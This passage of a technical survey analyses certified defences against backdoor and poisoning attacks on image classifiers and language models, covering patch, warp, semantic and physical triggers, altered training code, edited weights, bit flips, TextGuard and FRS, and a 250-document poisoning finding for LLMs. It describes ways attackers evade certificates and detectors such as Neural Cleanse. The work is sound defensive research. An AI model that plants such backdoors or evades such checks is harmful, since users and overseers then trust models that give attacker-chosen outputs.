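A large patch lies outside any useful l-infinity ball, so a certificate against patches must instead cover every change confined to a region of a given shape, whatever the pixel values. Pham and Sun certified small MNIST networks this way, and BagFlip and PECAN can cover changes to a few pixels.

The warp in WaNet, a 2021 attack by Nguyen and Tran, is hard to see but can be large in pixel norms. Suppose an image contains a vertical white stroke, 20 pixels tall on a black background, and the warp moves it sideways by half a pixel. With simple interpolation, 20 pixels on one side fall from 1 to 0.5, and 20 on the other side rise from 0 to 0.5. This change has an l-infinity norm of 0.5 and an l2 norm of $\sqrt{40\times0.5^2}\approx3.2$, slightly more than the l2 norm of a white 3 by 3 patch on black.

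A more suitable certificate for warps would limit how far the pixels move rather than how much their brightness changes. Ruoss and colleagues computed such certificates against evasion attacks in 2021, but none of the backdoor certificates described earlier limits pixel movement. A vote over noisy copies disabled WaNet in the *CBD* experiments, but it came without a proof for warps.

A semantic trigger is a feature that some inputs already have, such as a rare car colour or a certain name in a film review. The attacker doesn't change the test input, so no limit on such changes can rule out the attack. A finished-model certificate may still be valid, because the model gives the same wrong label to a photograph with the feature and to every image near it. An accuracy test may also miss the attack. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that the feature must be rare, or the model couldn't be accurate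 on both its normal task and the backdoor. If one image in 1,000 has the feature, misclassifying all of them lowers accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points.

Certificates for the training data work better against semantic backdoors. When the test input is unchanged, a training-stability certificate guarantees the label that clean training would have produced, which is what the user wants. Bagging and DPA can therefore cover a semantic backdoor, whatever feature triggers it, if the attacker poisoned few enough examples. RAB can't cover one that the attacker planted by changing labels.

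A physical trigger is a real object in the scene, like the Post-it note on the stop sign. Abbasi and colleagues cite experiments with sunglasses, stickers and T-shirts, in which the triggers often worked but were sensitive to placement, viewpoint and image quality. The object looks different in every photograph, so a certificate would have to cover many positions, sizes, angles and lighting conditions. A patch certificate covers the object only if all the pixels the object changes, including those in its shadow, fit inside the certified region. Abad and colleagues note that an attacker can also poison the training data physically, by putting stickers on real signs in the hope that someone photographs them for a training set.

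Some attacks use input-specific triggers. In Nguyen and Tran's 2020 attack, a generator makes a new pattern for every image. A certificate for trigger vectors shared across inputs doesn't cover this attack, but a sample-wise certificate does if every pattern stays within the certified radius.

### Certificates for patches and transformations

The objection about metrics is correct for any single certificate, but a defender can certify a model against more than one set of changes. For patches, Levine and Feizi proposed in 2020 to classify an image separately from each of many narrow strips and take a vote. An image 32 pixels wide has 32 strips that are four pixels wide, one starting at each column and wrapping around at the edge. A patch five pixels wide touches at most $5+4-1=8$ of them. If the right label leads by 26 votes to 6, the worst such patch can only reduce the lead to 18 to 14.

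This proof doesn't depend on the patch's brightness or on how the classifier was trained, so it still holds if the classifier has a backdoor. The drawback is that the classifier has to recognise objects from narrow strips.

If a transformation is controlled by one number, such as a rotation angle, the defender can add noise to that number. The angles of successive rotations add up, so a rotation trigger shifts the random angle just as an additive trigger shifts noisy pixels. With a noise standard deviation of 10 degrees and vote shares of 99% and 1%, the formula by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter would give a certified range of about 23 degrees in either direction. On real images, interpolation and lost corners make the addition inexact, so a sound certificate has to bound the error.

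Certificates against two separate attacks don't automatically cover their combination. Suppose a model is certified against any change to nine pixels, and separately against any change with an l-infinity norm of up to 5/255. Neither certificate covers a trigger that combines a white 3 by 3 patch with a faint shift everywhere else. The defender would need a third certificate for the combination. Certifying more families of triggers therefore helps only with the families that the defender has thought of.

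### What Cert-SSB proves

*Cert-SSB* (Qiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "sample-specific" certified defence, where "sample-specific" refers to the noise and not to input-specific triggers. RAB adds the same level of noise to every training image. Qiao and colleagues argue that images near a decision boundary need less noise than images far from it, so they search for the level that gives each image the largest certified radius. The rest of the method works like RAB.

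The guarantee from Qiao and colleagues is a training-stability certificate like RAB's, with a limit on the total l2 change to the training images. As in RAB, the patterns may differ from image to image. Qiao and colleagues also assume that the attacker can't alter the loss function or the architecture.

For $n$ training images with noise levels $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_n$, their theorem gives the radius

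$$r=\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i^2}}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

If all the noise levels are equal, this is $\sqrt n$ times RAB's radius, which can't be right in general because RAB's bound is tight. A counterexample has 100 training images of one pixel each, with a noise level of 1. Suppose the training procedure uses only the first image, whose value is 0, and returns label A whenever that image's noisy value is below 2.33. Label A then gets 99% of the votes. The theorem gives a radius of 23.3, but increasing the first image's value by 5 reduces A's share to 0.4%.

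For fixed noise levels, a correct condition divides each change by its own level:

$$\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{\|\delta_i\|_2^2}{\sigma_i^2}}<\frac12\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

The attacker may choose the images with the least noise, so the smallest noise level determines the worst case. Cert-SSB also computes the levels from the data, so an attacker who changes the data may change the levels too, and neither formula accounts for this. The average radii in the experiments are all below 2, so Qiao and colleagues probably computed them without the extra factor of $\sqrt n$.

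For a one-pixel trigger on ImageNette at a radius of 0.75, Cert-SSB's certified accuracy on triggered images was 26.7%, compared with 20.3% for RAB. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 1, it was 3.5%, compared with 8.4% for RAB. Each trigger had an l2 norm of 0.1, so a radius of 1.25 covers only 156 poisoned images. Cert-SSB's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was zero at that radius. The attacker poisoned 5% of the training set, which would be 500 images even if the experiment used only two of the ten classes.

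The MNIST results are also less impressive than they look. Both methods had a certified accuracy of about 46% on triggered images at small radii. Almost all the reported percentages fit a test set of 2,115 images, the number of 0s and 1s in the MNIST test set. Of these, 980 (46.34%) are 0s, and 0 was the target class. A model that labeled every triggered image 0 would get the same score, so the attack may have succeeded on nearly every 1.

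Qiao and colleagues estimate how long the noise search takes by counting only the poisoned images, at about two seconds each on CIFAR-10. A defender doesn't know which images are poisoned, and searching all 50,000 one at a time would take about 28 hours.

### Altered training code

An attacker can also plant a backdoor without changing the training data. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov studied an attacker who changes only the code that computes the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. During training, this code creates triggered examples and trains the model to give them the attacker's label. They call the attack blind because the attacker never sees the data, the training run or the finished model. They consider it realistic because companies build on code from many outside contributors, and the tests in three popular libraries checked only the shape of the loss, not its value.

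Certificates based on training can't rule out a backdoor planted by the training code, because they compare two runs of the same code. In the notation $h(x,D)$, the code is part of $h$. If the code plants a backdoor, $h(x+t,D)$ is the target class even when $D$ is clean. All 1,000 of RAB's models could learn the backdoor and vote for the target class, which would give a large certified radius. The certificate would still be valid, because poisoned data didn't cause the wrong label.

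Limiting the influence of each example doesn't stop the blind attack either. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tried DP-SGD with settings that stopped an attack that poisoned 1% of the data. The blind attack still succeeded 99% of the time, with the same 66% accuracy on the main task. DP-SGD works against poison that appears in few examples, but the blind attack's altered code adds the backdoor to every batch.

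A finished-model certificate still applies when the attacker controls the training code, because it concerns only the trained network. However, the attacker can plant a trigger outside the certified set. The verifier must also be honest.

Detectors are more exposed. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov added a term to the loss that made the network resist the small patches that Neural Cleanse searches for. Neural Cleanse then found a larger patch for the backdoored network than for a clean one, although the backdoor still worked 99.9% of the time. They also warn that models trained on clean data for comparison would contain the backdoor too if the defender trained them with the altered code. This would undermine the shadow models in CBD.

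Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggest checking the code through its computational graph, a record of the operations that produce the loss. An expert inspects and signs the correct graph, and the software compares every training step with it. They assume that the attacker can change only the loss code. They know of no efficient way around this defence, but they don't prove that none exists.

### Weights, architecture and data order

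An attacker who edits the weights of a published model bypasses the training data. Abbasi and colleagues describe such attacks on shared encoders, which turn images into features that other models use. Many downstream classifiers then inherit the backdoor. RAB and DP-SGD don't certify pretrained weights, so they don't cover such an encoder. A finished-model certificate covers the weights if the verifier checks them after the edit.

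A partition vote can tolerate a few edited models because each has only one vote, but an attacker who can edit one model file can often edit the others too.

An attacker could also change the architecture, for example by adding a branch that responds to a pattern, like the signature checker of Goldwasser and colleagues. If every model has the same malicious branch, comparing training sets can't reveal its effect. A finished-model verifier includes the branch in its calculation if it analyses the network the user runs and can handle all the network's operations.

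The order of the training examples matters too, because each weight update depends on the updates before it. An attacker who changes only the order leaves every example intact, so the distance between the clean and the altered dataset is zero. The predicted label might still change, and training certificates don't rule this out because they assume that the order is fixed or random. For example, Abstract Gradient Training assumes a fixed order, and DP-SGD relies on drawing each batch at random.

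### Changes after certification

A certificate for a finished model no longer applies once the weights change. Fine-tuning on new data can weaken the model's robustness or add a backdoor, so the owner has to run the verifier again. A training certificate also doesn't apply to the fine-tuned model unless the certified procedure includes the new data and the extra training.

A bit flip in memory can change a weight. Abbasi and colleagues cite work from 2023 on models that behave normally until a single flip during deployment activates a backdoor. The owner can store a hash of the certified weights and check it whenever loading the model, but this would not detect a flip that happens after the check.

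A verifier could in principle allow for small changes to the weights by giving each weight an interval, as Abstract Gradient Training does. The certificate would then still hold after any fine-tuning that kept the weights inside their intervals. It wouldn't cover all bit flips, because a single flip in the common 32-bit floating-point format can turn a weight of 0.5 into about $1.7\times10^{38}$.

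### Coverage by attack

In the first seven rows of this table, the attacker poisons the training data within the assumed budget but does not tamper with the training code. "Poisoning only" means the triggered input gets the same label as it would after clean training, even if that label is wrong.

| Attack | Finished-model certificate | Training-stability certificate | Joint certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
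| Faint additive pattern | Yes, if its test-time norm is within the radius | Poisoning only, because the trigger may also work on a clean model | Yes, if both limits hold |
| Large patch | Only if the set consists of patches, as in Pham and Sun's tests | Poisoning only; bagging and DPA allow any patch, RAB only a small total norm | For a few pixels, with BagFlip or PECAN |
| Image warp | Only if the set limits pixel movement, which no backdoor certificate here does | Poisoning only; bagging and DPA allow any altered image | No, for want of a suitable test-time set |
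| Semantic feature | No, because the test input doesn't change | Yes with bagging or DPA, because clean training is the right comparison | Yes, even with no change allowed at test time |
| Physical object | Only if all its effects fit a certified region | Poisoning only; bagging and DPA allow any object | Only if all its effects fit the test-time set |
| Input-specific pattern | Yes if sample-wise, no if the proof assumes one shared vector | Poisoning only; the training patterns may differ | Yes, if each pattern is within the limits |
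| Word or phrase | Only if the set limits edits to the text | Poisoning only, if the defender splits or samples the texts | For a few trigger words, with TextGuard |
| Altered loss code | Yes for triggers in the set, because the verifier checks the result | No, because the comparison model has the same backdoor | Only the limit on test-time changes, if honest code enforces it |
| Weights edited before certification | Yes for triggers in the set, because the verifier sees the edit | No, because the edit isn't a change to the data | Only the limit on test-time changes |
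| Altered architecture | Yes for triggers in the set, if the verifier analyses the deployed network | No, because the comparison model has the same architecture | Only the limit on test-time changes |
| Chosen data order | Yes for triggers in the set, because the order no longer matters | No, because the proof assumes a fixed or random order | Only the limit on test-time changes |
| Weights changed after certification | No, because the proof was for other weights | No, because the change wasn't part of the certified training | No, for the same reason |

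### Certified defences for text

Text has no natural equivalent of a faint pattern, because a word is either present or absent. Certificates for text therefore limit the number of trigger words or edits.

TextGuard (Pei et al., 2024) uses a hash to assign every word to one of several groups. It splits each text's words among the groups, trains one model per group and takes a vote. All copies of a trigger word end up in the same group, in training and at test time, so a two-word trigger can affect at most two votes. Unlike DPA, TextGuard covers the test input as well as the training texts. However, each part of a split text keeps the text's label, so splitting the words doesn't by itself limit the harm from wrong labels.

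He, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing*, consider a user who downloads a poisoned language model and fine-tunes it to classify texts. The user has no access to the poisoned pretraining data. The method, FRS for short, works as follows:

1. Fine-tune the model, adding noise to the weights of its last ten layers at every step.
2. Make 20 copies of the result, each with fresh noise in those layers.
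3. For each text, search for passages whose alteration has the greatest effect on the model's output, since they may contain a trigger.
4. Randomly edit the text, mainly in those passages, and take a vote among the 20 copies.

The size of a trigger is the number of tokens (words or word pieces) that the attacker inserts, deletes, replaces or swaps with a neighbour, as a share of the text's length. The goal is a joint guarantee that, with no limit on the poisoning, the triggered text gets the same label that a model with clean pretraining would give the clean text.

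For their certificate, He and colleagues assume that their smoothed model agrees with the clean model on the clean text. They write that this is "approximately guaranteed" if the fine-tuning steps are small enough. Small steps keep the weights close to the poisoned model that the user downloaded, which does not prove that the smoothed model agrees with the clean one. A competent attacker preserves most clean answers, but the certificate assumes agreement on each individual text.

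The theorem then requires

$$p-\left(1-\omega^{k}\right)>0.5,$$

where $p$ is a lower bound on the leading label's vote share, $k$ is the number of trigger tokens, and $\omega$ is the probability of randomizing each of them. With 20 unanimous votes and 95% confidence, $p$ is about 0.86, so $\omega^k$ must exceed 0.64. If $\omega$ is 0.95, the theorem covers triggers of up to eight tokens. It also assumes that the trigger lies inside the passages found in step 3. The search has no guarantee of finding it, and an attacker who knows the method could try to design a trigger that it misses.

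He and colleagues compared FRS with TextGuard on film reviews (SST-2), offensive posts (OffensEval) and news topics (AG's News), with the same number of models for both. BERT-base is a language model with about 110 million parameters, and LLaMA3-8B has about 8 billion. These are the success rates of the most powerful of the three attacks, along with the average certified radius as a share of tokens:

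| Dataset | Defence | Attack success, BERT-base | Attack success, LLaMA3-8B | Average radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | TextGuard | 52.6% | 30.0% | 27.5% |
| SST-2 | FRS | 45.1% | 26.8% | 34.9% |
| OffensEval | TextGuard | 52.1% | 31.0% | 29.4% |
| OffensEval | FRS | 42.6% | 24.3% | 37.0% |
| AG's News | TextGuard | 46.0% | 29.8% | 21.7% |
| AG's News | FRS | 37.0% | 23.7% | 29.2% |

FRS did better than TextGuard throughout and kept more accuracy on clean texts. He et al. attribute TextGuard's lower accuracy to how it breaks up sentences. An average radius of about a third of the tokens is hard to reconcile with attacks that still succeed about 40% of the time. Either the triggers were unusually long, the certificates covered few of the attacked texts, or the theorem's assumptions failed.

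### Poisoned documents in large training sets

Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported in October 2025 that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models of every size they tested. That is a tiny share of a large training set, but it is a lot for a vote-counting certificate to cover.

In DPA, one added document can change one vote. Even if all $N$ models agree at first, 250 added documents can make the vote $N-250$ to 250, so the defender needs at least 500 separately trained models. If the leader has only 80% of the votes and a single rival has the rest, the defender needs 834. These numbers double if the attacker replaces documents instead of adding them.

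With 500 models, each would train on about 0.2% of the documents. Bagging has a similar limit, because a bag can hold only about 0.28% of the training set before the chance of drawing at least one of the 250 documents reaches one half. A language model trained on so little data would be much weaker than one trained on all of it.

Like any DPA certificate, this one wouldn't cover the trigger in the prompt. Voting also needs a fixed list of possible answers. The models could vote on a longer reply token by token, but each token would then need its own certificate.
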